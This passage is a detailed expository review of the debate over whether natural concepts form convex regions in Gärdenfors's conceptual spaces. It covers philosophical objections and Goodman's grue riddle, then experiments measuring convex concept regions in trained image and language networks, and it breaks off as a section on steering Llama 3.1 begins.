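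Kumar and colleagues expect the six coordinates together to predict people's judgements of similarity better than the original vectors do, but they have not tested this. They also have not tested whether differences in sweetness and saltiness combine as they would within one domain. Their results give six fairly good rankings of food but do not show whether these form a space of taste.

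## Concepts as convex regions, and the dispute over convexity

Most regions of a conceptual space do not correspond to any concept that people use. For example, a region of colour space could contain turquoise, two shades of brown and everything close to white, but it would be surprising to find a language with a word for it. To distinguish natural properties, such as red or sweet, from arbitrary regions like this one, Gärdenfors defines a natural property as a convex region of a single domain. This means that if two colours are both red, every colour between them is red too.

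Gärdenfors treats convexity as necessary but not sufficient for a property to be natural. For example, "not black" is probably a convex region, because cutting the black tip off the colour spindle leaves a solid without gaps or dents, but few people would call it a natural property.

Concepts such as apple and dog involve more than one domain. In his book, Gärdenfors defines a natural concept as a set of regions in several domains, together with weights for how much each domain matters and information about how the regions are correlated. That definition does not mention convexity. He later required each region to be convex within its own domain, and in 2004 he wrote that a natural concept is "a convex region of a conceptual space", which seems to mean the combined space of all the domains. These two requirements are not equivalent, because apples could have a convex range of colours and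 a convex range of sweetness while the combinations found in real apples form a curved band, which is not convex.

In *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, the philosopher José Hernández-Conde compares convexity with two weaker conditions. A region is connected if one can travel between any two of its points without leaving it, as in a horseshoe. It is star-shaped if it has at least one point from which straight lines to all the others stay inside the region, as in a five-pointed star. Every convex region is star-shaped, and every star-shaped region is connected. On a single line, such as weight or temperature, all three conditions mean having no gaps, so convexity is stronger than the other two only in two or more dimensions.

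### Colours and vessels

The best evidence for convexity comes from colour. The linguist Gerhard Jäger examined colour terms in languages around the world and found that they cover convex regions, with negligible deviations. The philosopher Igor Douven found something similar for vessels. He constructed a space of vessel shapes and asked people which were vases and which were bowls. For each person, he took the smallest convex region containing everything that person had called a bowl. With few exceptions, the region contained only vessels that person had called bowls.

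These results show that convex categories are common where the dimensions come from perception, but not that a category has to be convex. Hernández-Conde points out, and Gärdenfors agrees, that they do not guarantee convexity in other domains. Douven's work on vases and bowls extends the evidence slightly beyond simple properties, but he tested only their shape.

### From prototypes to convex cells

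Gärdenfors also argues for convexity from prototypes. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed that people consider some members of a category more typical than others. Robins are considered more typical birds than eagles, for example, and eagles more typical than chickens. A convex region can represent these differences because it has a middle. The prototype is a central point, and things are less typical the farther they lie from it.

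The argument also runs from prototypes to regions. Start with the prototypes alone and let every other point join the nearest one. This divides the space into cells, which mathematicians call a Voronoi tessellation. Suppose an invented space of animals has two dimensions, with the prototype for dogs at (0, 0) and the prototype for foxes at (6, 0). An animal at (x, y) counts as a dog if it is closer to the dog prototype. Comparing squared distances gives the same answer and avoids square roots:

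x² + y² < (x − 6)² + y²

The squares of x and y cancel, which leaves x < 3. The boundary is a straight line halfway between the prototypes, and the region on either side of a straight line is convex. If there are also prototypes for wolves and cats, the cell for dogs contains only the points nearer to the dog prototype than to any other. This cell is convex because it is the overlap of several convex regions, which is always convex.

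Gärdenfors thinks these cells make concepts easy to remember and quick to learn. A learner doesn't have to remember the category of every point, because the prototypes and the distance measure determine it. The learner can use the average of the examples seen so far in each category as its prototype, so a few examples are enough to divide the whole space. A new example shifts one prototype, which changes only that category's boundaries with its neighbours.

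Gärdenfors's argument from communication relies on a model by Jäger. A speaker sees a colour but has fewer words than there are colours. The listener hears a word and picks a colour, and both do better the closer that colour is to what the speaker saw. The best strategy is for the listener to pick a central colour for each word and for the speaker to choose the word whose central colour is nearest. If both keep the habits that succeed, their words end up dividing the colours into Voronoi cells, even though neither started with a prototype.

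Hernández-Conde objects that prototypes guarantee only star-shaped regions. Suppose an object O belongs with prototype P, so no other prototype Q is closer to it, and let A be any point on the straight line from O to P. Since going from O to Q directly is never longer than going by way of A,

d(A, Q) ≥ d(O, Q) − d(O, A) ≥ d(O, P) − d(O, A) = d(A, P)

So A is at least as close to P as to Q, and it belongs with P too. This holds for both Euclidean and city-block distance. Star-shaped cells would also explain why some birds are more typical than others, and they require no more memory or examples than convex ones. In his rejoinder, *Convexity is a testable prediction in the theory of conceptual spaces*, Gärdenfors accepts that a consistent prototype theorist need expect only star-shaped regions. He proposes convexity as a stronger hypothesis and notes that it also covers concepts without a prototype,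 such as "long" and "heavy".

The arguments from typicality, economy and learning therefore make convexity necessary only if the distance is Euclidean and all prototypes count equally. The same goes for the argument from communication. Hernández-Conde says that citing Jäger's model begs the question, because the model assumes Euclidean distance. This criticism is too harsh if one takes the result to be only that successful communication leads to convex categories in Euclidean domains. But the model cannot show that a given domain is Euclidean.

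### When the cells are not convex

City-block distance, which adds up the differences on the two dimensions, can give a different result. With the dog prototype still at (0, 0) and the fox prototype moved to (8, 4), an animal at (1, 8) is 9 from the dog and 11 from the fox, and one at (5, 0) is 5 from the dog and 7 from the fox, so both are dogs. The animal halfway between them, at (3, 4), is 7 from the dog and 5 from the fox, so it is a fox.

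Within a domain, Euclidean distance usually fits people's judgements better, but Hernández-Conde points out that the fit is not perfect. Both measures belong to a family,

d(x, y) = (Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

in which p = 1 gives city-block distance and p = 2 gives Euclidean distance. In one experiment with integral dimensions, by Handel and Imai, the best value was 1.7, and Hernández-Conde shows that cells already bend slightly at that value. Gärdenfors answers that a good Euclidean fit is one of the criteria by which psychologists classify dimensions as integral, so it is part of a definition and not an argument for Euclidean distance. He also grants that convexity and the nearest-prototype rule can conflict when distance is not Euclidean, and says that experiments have to show what people's categories are like in such spaces. In those cases, convexity can no longer draw support from the rule.

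Unequal weights can break convexity even when the distance is Euclidean. Hernández-Conde imagines someone who has seen hundreds of dogs but only a few foxes, and who is therefore more ready to call an unfamiliar animal a dog. He models this by multiplying the distance from each prototype by a weight such as 1 + 1/n, where n is the number of examples behind the prototype. The weight is 2 for a category known from a single example and close to 1 for one known from hundreds. With the prototypes back at (0, 0) and (6, 0), and the distance from the fox doubled, an animal counts as a fox if

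4 · ((x − 6)² + y²) < x² + y²

This time the squares do not cancel. Multiplying out and rearranging gives

(x − 8)² + y² < 16

The foxes occupy a disc with centre (8, 0) and radius 4, and the dogs occupy everything outside it. The points (8, 5) and (8, −5) are both in the dog region, but their midpoint, (8, 0), is in the fox disc.

The region for dogs is not star-shaped either. An animal at (13, 0) counts as a dog because its distance from the dog prototype, 13, is less than twice its distance from the fox prototype, 7, but the straight line from there to the dog prototype runs through the fox region. The weighted rule can thus produce regions that also fail the star-shaped condition, which Hernández-Conde suggests as a possible replacement for convexity. His proof assumes equal weights, so it does not cover this case.

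If a dimension such as sweetness counts double for every prototype, the space stretches but the boundaries stay straight, so the regions remain convex. Only weights that differ from one prototype to another can make regions non-convex, and Gärdenfors says he knows of no psychological data in favour of categorising that way. Hernández-Conde agrees that his own proposal needs testing. Oddly, it allows an animal almost twice as close to the fox prototype as to the dog prototype to count as a dog.

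### Apples, swans and mountains

Hernández-Conde also looks for non-convex concepts among Gärdenfors's own examples. An apple has a dimple at the stem, so its outline is not convex. Gärdenfors replies that this confuses physical space with the space of shapes. Convexity requires that any shape between two apple shapes is also an apple shape, so the apples themselves can have dimples. For example, if apple outlines differ only in one number, such as a radius, every value between those of two apples also gives an apple outline.

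He is right about the confusion, but a family of shapes that differ in only one number is convex almost by construction. The test is more informative when apples, pears and tomatoes lie in the same shape space. Gärdenfors admits that his prediction about shapes is not directly testable until somebody specifies the structure of that space.

Swans are a harder case because they are black or white but never the greys in between, so their region in the colour domain seems to be two separate pieces. Gärdenfors answers that colour does not determine what counts as a swan. European explorers accepted the black birds of Australia as swans, and people would accept a yellow one too if it were otherwise like a swan. On this view, the concept allows every colour, so its region is the whole colour domain, which is convex.

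This is plausible for swans, but it needs a rule for deciding which domains determine a concept. Without one, a defender could dismiss any domain in which a concept has a gap. Peacocks and peahens differ in both shape and colour, with nothing in between, yet at least one of these domains presumably helps people recognise the species. Hernández-Conde makes a similar point about apples, which can be red or green although orange lies between them.

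Gärdenfors represents the concept of a mountain as a region whose dimensions are height and width. He adopts a suggestion by Adams and Raubal that a very high formation is a mountain whatever its width, while a lower and very wide one might not be, which makes the region roughly triangular. A triangle is convex, but Hernández-Conde points out that nobody has given a reason why its long side should be straight rather than curve inwards. Researchers could test this by taking two formations that people only just accept as mountains and asking whether one halfway between them is also a mountain.

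He has similar doubts about verbs, which Gärdenfors represents as changes, with an arrow from the old state to the new one. Since a state such as "cold" is a whole region, a verb such as "warm up" needs many arrows, from every cold point to every warm one, and Hernández-Conde doubts that these arrows form a convex set. They do form one if only their length and direction matter, because averaging two arrows gives one that runs from the midpoint of their starting points to the midpoint of their end points, and both midpoints lie in their regions if these are convex. Gärdenfors and his co-authors acknowledge that verbs that link a force to its result are harder.

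### A law that could be false

In *Convexity Is an Empirical Law in the Theory of Conceptual Spaces* (2019), Gärdenfors's general answer is that Hernández-Conde has misunderstood the status of convexity. Gärdenfors regards it as a prediction that could turn out to be false, not a requirement that every application of the theory must satisfy, and says it gives the theory most of its empirical content. He takes the long list of possible violations as evidence of how much convexity rules out. He says Hernández-Conde has shown only that the prediction might fail, without producing a valid counterexample.

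Treating convexity as an empirical law answers the charge that it lacks a proof, since empirical laws do not have proofs. It also makes Gärdenfors's other grounds less important. If prototypes and cognitive economy support only star-shaped regions, the stronger claim that regions are convex rests on measurements, and the good measurements are mostly of colour.

Testing the prediction also requires fixing the space beforehand, because even for colour, whether a region is convex depends on the space chosen, as the philosopher Thomas Mormann shows in *Natural Predicates and Topological Structures of Conceptual Spaces*. Reddish violet is a single stretch of the colour circle, but it splits into two pieces on a line with red at one end and violet at the other. The arc from blue to green is a single piece of the circle, but it is no longer convex if adding saturation turns the circle into a disc,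 because the straight line between its ends passes through duller colours. Even on the circle, two routes connect any two hues. If both routes count as "between", the only convex region with more than one hue is the whole circle. Mormann prefers connectedness, which avoids these difficulties and requires no measure of distance.

The result of Douven's test also depends on the number of dimensions. If fourteen fruits need the full thirteen dimensions, each fruit is a corner of the resulting solid. No fruit then lies between any of the others, so every possible grouping passes the test, including groupings that make no sense. In two dimensions, many groupings would fail. This problem could be much worse when measuring convexity in trained networks, where activation vectors can have thousands of dimensions.

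### "Grue" and the choice of dimensions

Gärdenfors first proposed convexity in 1990 as an answer to Nelson Goodman's riddle about induction. Something is "grue" if it is green before some date, say 2000, and blue from then on, and "bleen" if it is blue before that date and green from then on. In 1999, every emerald that anyone had examined fitted "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two generalisations implied different colours for 2001. People project "green" into the future, but not "grue". Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" can't explain this preference, because someone who started with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green".

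Gärdenfors adds time to the colour circle, which produces a cylinder. Green is a straight band along the cylinder, while grue follows the green band until 2000 and then jumps to the blue band. The grue region is not convex, because a straight path from a green point in 1999 to a blue point in 2050 is still green in 2001, when grue things must be blue. *Reasoning about Categories in Conceptual Spaces* credits Gärdenfors with sidestepping the problems of induction in this way.

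But Täljedal, in *Conceptual Space and Projectibility*, redraws the cylinder with grue and bleen as the basic hues, so that grue becomes the straight band and green the one that jumps. Every region on the new colour circle is convex, and each colour keeps the same neighbours before and after 2000. Mormann constructs much the same "Goodmanian" cylinder and also finds that grue is convex on it and green is not. Gärdenfors had conceded in 1990 that such a space is easy to construct, but rejected it because its dimensions are not natural. Täljedal seems right to conclude that the choice of dimensions, not convexity, excludes "grue". Convexity can explain why "green" is a better property than "grue" for creatures who already perceive green and blue, but not why they should perceive those hues rather than grue and bleen.

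In human psychology, researchers can derive the space from similarity judgements before they ask how people categorise things. Similarity ratings from a single day would not separate green from grue, since the neighbouring colours are the same, but comparisons between things seen before and after the date would. Täljedal's date has passed, and people presumably did not think that green emeralds had changed colour in 2000. Convexity can be tested in a space derived from similarity judgements, but hardly in one made by hand, like Banaee and Lowry's space of chess strategies.

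Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman’s new riddle of induction*, combines Gärdenfors's proposal with a constraint from measurement. Scorzato holds that we have to define the complexity of a model's assumptions together with what counts as a direct measurement. The appeal to measurement has some force because an instrument can detect green from light alone but also needs the date to detect grue.

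### "Mortal" and "fragile"

Täljedal's other objection is that properties describing how a thing can change are projectible although their regions are not convex. "All men are mortal" is a standard example of a generalisation that people rightly project, but if we plot alive and dead against time, mortality appears as a step from one state to the other, much like the jump in grue. Similarly, fragile things stay whole under a weak impact and break under a strong one, and inflammable things start to burn at a certain temperature.

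He then suggests that "grue" may be an ordinary property of this kind. Looking at green emeralds in 1999 doesn't confirm that emeralds are grue, just as looking at one living person doesn't confirm that people are mortal. One would have to observe an emerald both before and after the date in the definition of "grue". On this view, "all emeralds are grue" fails because of what we know about emeralds, not because of the geometry of the word.

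A defender of convexity can instead represent fragility by the force needed to break a thing. Fragile things then occupy the low end of a line, which is a convex region. Täljedal's step describes the history of a single glass, while this line compares different glasses, and a property in Gärdenfors's sense is about such comparisons. But "grue" can be made convex in the same way, by using the date on which a thing turns from green to blue as the dimension. Grue things then occupy a single point, which is also convex. So the defence works for "fragile" only because it uses a dimension that people have independent reasons to care about.

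### Nouns and correlated domains

Colours are convenient for testing convexity, but they are not the most obvious examples of natural concepts. Children learn many words for animals and objects before words for colours, and "it is snow" is more informative than "it is white" because it also conveys temperature and texture. Such nouns are useful largely because properties in different domains are correlated, so someone who recognises a dog by its shape can expect it to bark. Evidence that colour terms name convex regions therefore does not settle whether the region for dogs, in a combined space of shape, sound and behaviour, is also convex.

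Bechberger and Kühnberger argue that a concept's region should not have to be convex. They treat the concept of a child as a region with two dimensions, age and height, and use city-block distance because people can judge the two separately. Under this distance, a point is between two others if it is between them on each dimension, so the only convex regions are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. A box that includes babies and fourteen-year-olds has to include one-year-olds who are 1.40 metres tall. It covers the right ranges of age and height, but doesn't capture that children get taller as they get older.

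Their solution is to build a concept from several boxes that share a common overlap. One box might cover ages 0 to 6 and heights from 0.5 to 1.2 metres, and another ages 4 to 14 and heights from 1.0 to 1.7 metres. Both contain a five-year-old who is 1.1 metres tall. The combined region is star-shaped around that point, because a direct route from there to any other point in the region stays within one of the boxes. The region roughly follows the correlation between age and height, and it leaves out the extremely tall one-year-old.

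It is less clear that the concept of a child should exclude that baby. If a one-year-old reached 1.40 metres, people would be astonished but would still call it a child. The star-shaped region describes which children exist, while the box is closer to what people would accept as a child. One could keep the convex region for the concept and separately record how common each combination of age and height is. Finer concepts such as "infant", "toddler" and "teenager" can also capture the correlation between age and height, since each fits into a fairly small box with few empty corners.

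Experiments on learning suggest that convexity may reflect a more general expectation about frequencies. Fried and Holyoak found that people easily learn a category whose examples cluster around a middle value. Flannagan and colleagues found that people had difficulty learning categories in which extreme values were common and middle ones rare. Even those who learned such a category tended to accept the middle values and doubt the extreme ones. People seem to expect frequencies to have a single peak, which is close to expecting that whatever lies between two members is also a member. These results support convexity as a habit of human learners, but they do not show that the categories themselves must be convex.

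### Natural, or merely easy to think with?

Gärdenfors and Douven (2020), in *What are natural concepts?*, no longer rely on convexity alone. They propose that natural concepts are the cells of an optimally designed similarity space. A good design has few enough concepts to remember but enough to be informative. Its prototypes represent their categories well and are easy to tell apart, and people can learn the concepts from a few examples. These criteria give a reason to prefer "red" to "not black", which convexity alone does not.

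All of these standards concern the needs of a mind. In a 2024 paper on Goodman's riddle, Scholz asks whether meeting those needs is enough to justify using convex concepts in induction. On his reconstruction, Gärdenfors answers that the concepts we project are mostly convex, and that convex concepts have been successful in reasoning because they are natural. But Gärdenfors explains naturalness by evolution, and Scholz replies that poor reasoning can also help a creature survive. For example, a hiker who mistakes boulders for bears will outlive one who makes the opposite mistake. Scholz concludes that Gärdenfors describes our inductive habits better than Goodman did but justifies them no better, because he too relies on their past success.

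Scholz and Vosgerau (2025), in *Conceptual spaces: Naturalness or cognitive sparseness?*, argue that convexity and cognitive economy help to exclude contrived concepts such as "grue" or "cat-or-dog", but that this makes the remaining concepts "cognitively sparse" rather than "natural". For example, the criteria do not exclude the concept of an orc. Fantasy readers have a prototype of an orc and can easily learn the concept, and it probably covers a convex region, but there are no orcs to investigate. In 2024, Scholz thought that naturalness also required a strong form of realism, on which natural kinds exist independently of our minds. He and Vosgerau now look for the additional requirement in systematic interaction with the world, above all through scientific measurement.

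Cognitive sparseness may be all Gärdenfors needs for a theory of how people think, since people do think about things that don't exist, such as orcs. But it is not enough to establish that a concept corresponds to anything outside the mind. The same caution applies to a convex region in a trained network, which could group photographs by a shared watermark as neatly as by the animal they show.

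## Are concept regions convex in trained networks?

Douven's test for bowls would be useless inside a large network, because almost any grouping passes it when there are more dimensions than examples. In a layer with 768 units, even a group of fifty pictures chosen at random would pass.

*On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) introduces two tests that avoid this problem. The paper uses them to test whether the regions a network uses to classify things are convex, as Gärdenfors hypothesized that concepts are.

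### Straight lines and stepping stones

Their first test uses the ordinary definition. A region is Euclidean convex if, for any two of its points x and y and any t between 0 and 1, it also contains the point

t·x + (1 − t)·y

To score a class such as apples at one layer, they sample pairs of pictures that the model classifies as apples. They place 10 evenly spaced points on the straight line between the two activation vectors. No picture produced these points, so they run each one through the remaining layers to see how the model classifies it. If the model classifies nine of the ten as apples, the pair scores 0.9. The class's score is the average over all the pairs.

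Graph convexity replaces the straight line with a path through real examples, which makes more sense if the activation vectors lie on a curved surface. A program connects each example to its 10 nearest neighbours and finds the shortest path along these connections from one apple to another. The region is graph convex if every pair of apples has a shortest path that stays among apples. A pair's score is the share of examples between the two ends that the model classifies as apples. If it classifies two of them as apples and one as a pear, the score is about 0.67. Direct neighbours score 1, and pairs with no path between them score 0.

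The graph and Euclidean convexity scores can disagree. Suppose the apple pictures form a horseshoe, and the model would classify any point in the gap as a pear, though no picture lands there. The apple region can be graph convex because paths between apples go around the bend, but it is not Euclidean convex. A region shaped like a straight strip is Euclidean convex, but if all its apple pictures are at the two ends, the shortest path between them in the graph may run through pears just outside the strip. The two scores had a correlation of 0.57 across the classes that Tětková and colleagues studied.

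### Five kinds of data

They tested five models, each first trained on unlabelled data, most of them by filling in hidden parts of the input. To get classes from each model, they froze it and trained a single linear layer on top to predict the labels. They compared this with a fine-tuned version, in which training on the labels changed the network itself. The table gives the accuracy of both versions, along with the graph convexity the frozen model would have if the labels were random.

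| Data | Model | Classes | Score with random labels (%) | Accuracy, frozen (%) | Accuracy, fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | data2vec | 1,000 | 0.13 | 46.8 | 83.6 |
| Wrist movements | a network trained on UK Biobank recordings | 4 | 25.05 | 72.2 | 77.0 |
| Spoken digits | wav2vec 2.0 | 10 | 9.15 | 64 | 99.9 |
| Newsgroup posts | RoBERTa | 20 | 5.13 | 60 | 68.9 |
| Blood cells | I-JEPA | 8 | 12.74 | 85.3 | 93.5 |

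With random labels, the score is roughly 1/C for C classes, because about one in C of the examples on any path belongs to the right class by chance. The real scores were well above this for all five kinds of data, and fine-tuning generally raised them further. For blood cells, it raised graph convexity in the last layer from 78.4 to 98.9 per cent. For wrist movements, Euclidean convexity was already about 80 per cent in the first layer measured.

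Gärdenfors argues that convex concepts are easier to learn from a few examples. Tětková and colleagues looked for a parallel in neural networks by comparing each class's convexity before fine-tuning with its recall (the share of the class's examples that the model classifies correctly) after fine-tuning. The correlation was 0.22 for graph convexity and 0.24 for Euclidean convexity, so convexity accounts for only about 5 or 6 per cent of the variation in recall (the square of the correlation).

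*Nature Communications* published a revised version of *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* in 2025. Its supplement gives a correlation of 0.265 between graph convexity and accuracy for the 1,000 classes of photographs, so convexity accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in accuracy. A straight line fitted to all five kinds of data together, with only 50 of the photograph classes, accounts for 27 per cent. But convexity scores depend on the number of classes and are not comparable between kinds of data, so part of this figure may reflect differences between the datasets. Within single datasets, the figure is 18 per cent for blood cells, 12 per cent for text and less than 1 per cent for spoken digits, where recall was almost perfect and there was little variation to explain. It is 69 per cent for wrist movements, but that comes from only four classes.

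Jensen (2025), in *Peeking inside AI brains*, an article from the researchers' university, says that convexity predicts how well a model will do after fine-tuning, but it is only a weak predictor for individual classes of photographs. The correlation also doesn't show that convexity helps a network learn, since a class whose members all look alike could be both more convex and easier to learn.

### What the last layer guarantees

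Jensen quotes Lars Kai Hansen, who led the study, as saying that convexity "might be a fundamental property that emerges naturally as machines learn". However, Tětková and colleagues prove that Euclidean convexity is always present in the last layer, so it does not have to emerge there through learning.

A classifier's final step gives each class a score, which is a weighted sum of the activity values in the last layer. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order, so the class with the highest score wins. Suppose the last layer has two units with activity values z₁ and z₂, the score for "apple" is 2z₁ + z₂, and the score for "pear" is z₁ + 3z₂. At the point (3, 1), "apple" wins by 7 to 6, and at (5, 0) it wins by 10 to 5. Halfway between them, at (4, 0.5), the scores are 8.5 and 5.5, which are exactly the averages of the scores at the two ends.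 In general, if a(z) is the score of a class at the point z,

a(t·x + (1 − t)·y) = t·a(x) + (1 − t)·a(y)

If "apple" beats every other class at both ends, it therefore also beats them everywhere in between.

This proof works for any weights, including random ones, so an untrained network has convex regions in its last layer too. It also works for any label, so if someone trained the last layer to recognise "cat or lorry" as one class, that region would be convex. Gärdenfors uses convexity to distinguish natural concepts from contrived ones, but Euclidean convexity in the last layer cannot make that distinction.

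Convexity is not guaranteed in the earlier layers, because the processing that follows them is not linear. But the layer just before the last is only one round of processing away from it, so it would not be surprising if some of the convexity carried over. Results from the early layers are more informative. So is graph convexity, which can fall well short of 100 per cent even in the last layer, as it did in the blood-cell model before fine-tuning (78.4 per cent).

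The proof concerns the model's own labels, which can be wrong. The frozen photograph model classified fewer than half of its test pictures correctly, so many of the pictures in its "apple" region may show something else. Tětková and colleagues chose these labels to study how the model makes decisions, and they point out that the true classes need not be convex unless the model is always right. Gärdenfors's hypothesis is about people's concepts, so the true classes would be a better test of whether networks share them.

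This study's main evidence for Gärdenfors's view is that examples a model classifies alike tend to be connected through one another, even in layers where this isn't guaranteed. But random labels are a weak comparison, because any property that changes gradually across the space would score higher than they do, including whether a photograph was taken indoors. Comparing natural categories with contrived ones of the same size, such as "cat or lorry", would be a harder test if it used true labels in the middle layers.

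### Human categories in place of the model's

Some of the same researchers took a step in this direction in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková et al., 2024). They measured the graph convexity of 27 broad categories of pictured objects in six image models. People had sorted the objects into these categories, so the proof about a model's own labels does not apply. Random labels would score about 3.7 per cent. The models' last layers scored between 20 and 59 per cent before fine-tuning, and between 65 and 73 per cent after fine-tuning on a different set of labels.

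This is better evidence that categories made by people form connected regions in a network. But Dorszewski and colleagues also tested whether distances in the network matched human judgements of similarity. People had looked at three pictures at a time and picked the odd one out. For the network, the researchers paired the two pictures whose activation vectors had the smallest angle between them and counted the third as the odd one out. Random guesses would match people's choices a third of the time, and people agree with one another about 67 per cent of the time.

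The smaller version of the standard vision transformer had a convexity score of 56.5 per cent in its last layer but agreed with people only 34.7 per cent of the time, barely more than chance. Across the six models, fine-tuning raised convexity by an average of 26.9 percentage points but agreement with people by only 0.58 points, with individual models ranging from a gain of 10 points to a loss of 7.4. The two measures were more closely related in the first half of the networks, where both rose from layer to layer. In the late layers of the fine-tuned models, they were strongly negatively correlated.

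The last layers thus keep human categories fairly well together but don't place similar things near one another as people would. They have the regions of a conceptual space but largely lack its measure of similarity. The middle layers, where agreement with people was highest, are a more promising place to look for a conceptual space.

### From directions to corners

Convexity also appears in how a transformer combines information. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. DINOv2 divides each picture into 256 patches, with one token for each patch and five more tokens that belong to no patch. At each layer, every token has an activation vector with 768 values.

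Tokens exchange information through attention. An attention head computes a value vector from every token, and its output for a given token is a weighted average of these vectors, with positive weights that add up to 1. Fel and colleagues call this a convex mixture. If there are three value vectors, (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10), with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the output is (3, 2). For any such weights, the output lies in the triangle whose corners are the three value vectors. With more value vectors, the output lies in a polytope, a solid with flat sides and corners.

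A layer has several attention heads. It applies a linear transformation to each head's output, which keeps each polytope convex, and then adds the results. The possible totals therefore lie in the Minkowski sum of the transformed polytopes, the set of all points formed by adding one point from each. For example, the Minkowski sum of a triangle and a line segment sticking out of its plane is a prism.

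Fel and colleagues propose that a layer's activation vectors have this form as well, which they call the Minkowski representation hypothesis. The corners are "archetypes", and each polytope has its own group of archetypes, called a tile. Only a few tiles contribute to any one token. A patch of a rabbit's fur might have the activation vector

(0.8 rabbit + 0.2 fox) + (0.6 brown + 0.4 white) + (0.9 fluffy + 0.1 smooth)

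The weights in each pair of brackets add up to 1, and an activation vector can go no further toward "rabbit" than the rabbit corner. The linear representation hypothesis also treats an activation vector as a sum, but it sets no limit on how far the vector can go in the "rabbit" direction. This difference would matter for steering.

Fel and colleagues trace the idea to Gärdenfors and describe their hypothesis as a way of putting his theory into practice, with tiles as convex concepts and archetypes as prototypes. The match is loose, because a tile that ranges over all colours is more like a domain than a concept. Gärdenfors's prototypes are also normally in the middle of a region, while an archetype is at a corner. *The Polytopal Neural Network* (2026), which builds networks whose features have to lie inside learned polytopes, treats this second difference as important because corners capture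 extreme cases that averages hide. A typical apple would be near the middle of the apple region, while an archetype might be the reddest or the roundest apple.

### What the DINO measurements support

The mathematics of attention guarantees less than the hypothesis claims. The hypothesis needs a fixed set of archetypes, such as "rabbit" and "brown", but the corners of a head's polytope are the value vectors of the picture it is processing, so they change from picture to picture. The guarantee also covers only the output of attention, while the full activation vector includes contributions from other parts of the network, some of them nonlinear. As with softmax, the guarantee holds even for an untrained network, so only measurement can show whether training produces fixed and meaningful archetypes.

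Fel and colleagues first trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 arrows. It used eight of them for each token and recovered more than 88 per cent of the variation in the activation vectors. Many were easy to interpret. Some responded to the edges of objects, and others to depth cues such as shadows and converging lines. One kind, which they call "Elsewhere", responded everywhere in a picture except on a particular object, such as a rabbit, and stopped responding when the researchers removed the rabbit.

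The arrows were further from perpendicular to one another than the linear representation hypothesis would suggest. Some came in opposite pairs, such as one for white shirts and one for black shirts, which resemble the two ends of a quality dimension. In the late layers, information about a patch's position in the picture shrank to two dimensions, which is about the closest these results come to Gärdenfors's domain of ordinary space. Even after position information was removed, the tokens of a single picture formed a smooth, low-dimensional set, as they might if they were mixtures of a few archetypes.

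In the first of three measurements that bear more directly on the hypothesis, Fel and colleagues compared two routes between tokens. Straight lines soon moved away from any real activation vector. Shortest paths between neighbouring tokens stayed close, but this is almost automatic because they step from one real token to the next. The straight-line result is awkward for the hypothesis because a Minkowski sum of convex polytopes is itself convex, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The hypothesis can avoid this problem if tokens that use different tiles lie in different convex pieces, since a union of convex pieces need not be convex. But then only the pieces are convex, not the whole space. If straight lines also leave the data in data2vec, many of the points used to compute its Euclidean convexity score are vectors the model would never produce.

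The second measurement used archetypal analysis, which rebuilds each token as a convex mixture of a few archetypes that must themselves be mixtures of real tokens. Despite these restrictions, ten archetypes per picture gave a lower error than the sparse autoencoder. But the archetypes could differ from picture to picture, while the autoencoder had to use the same list of directions for all of them. Ten archetypes span at most nine dimensions, and the best flat nine-dimensional subspace for the same picture would have an error at least as low. The result therefore mainly confirms that the tokens of one picture can be approximated well in few dimensions.

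In the third measurement, Fel and colleagues sorted the archetypes by how often they occurred together and found distinct groups, as expected if there are tiles. They found no such groups among the autoencoder's arrows. They call the three results "compatible evidence, not proof" and do not claim to have refuted the linear representation hypothesis. They also note that DINOv2's training compares tokens with large sets of learned prototypes, which favours mixtures of landmarks. A model trained in another way might be organised differently.

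Related work on language models keeps the idea of regions or sums without relying on convexity. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides the space of activation vectors into regions, each with its own centre and a few directions of variation. A centre is closer to Gärdenfors's prototype than a corner is. But when the directions of variation differ between regions, the boundaries can curve, much as they did when Hernández-Conde gave dogs and foxes different weights. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) also describes activation vectors as a Minkowski sum, but allows some of the parts to be curved. One of these parts could be the circle of weekdays, which isn't convex.

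Even if DINOv2's activation vectors did form a Minkowski sum of polytopes, we could not tell from the vectors alone which polytopes were summed. Fel and colleagues prove that there is generally more than one way to break up such a sum. A regular hexagon, for example, is both the sum of three line segments and the sum of two triangles, so someone who knew only the hexagon could not tell whether the network had three dimensions with two ends each or two tiles with three archetypes each. Fel and colleagues suggest also looking at the attention weights and earlier layers, which contain information about how the network put the sum together.

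## Does the geometry shape what a language model does?

A language model can represent the weekdays in a circle without using that circle. Ordinary text reflects which days are close together, so a network trained to predict it may place neighbouring days near one another whether or not its later layers depend on their positions. As with anything a probe finds, researchers need to intervene on the circle to show that the model uses it.

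In image models that count objects, the layers where probes can read the count can differ from the layers where interventions change the answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that replacing the vectors of the objects' tokens in the middle layers changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count there. In the last layer, probes read the count accurately from those tokens, but replacing their vectors no longer changed the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) similarly reports that switching off features that mattered only to a probe changed a model's output much less than switching off features that mattered to both the probe and the output.

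Another test deletes information. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues used a probe to find the direction that carries a feature, removed that direction from the activation vectors, and measured how much the model's performance changed. This can show that a model relies on a direction or a plane, but it reveals little about the arrangement inside it. If a model stored the seven days at random points of a plane, deleting the plane would damage its answers just as badly. Testing the arrangement requires moving a vector along different routes and comparing the model's behavior along each.

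### A curve through the days of the week

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared such routes. They cite Gärdenfors for the idea that a domain such as the days of the week has its own measure of distance, and looked for this distance in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model.

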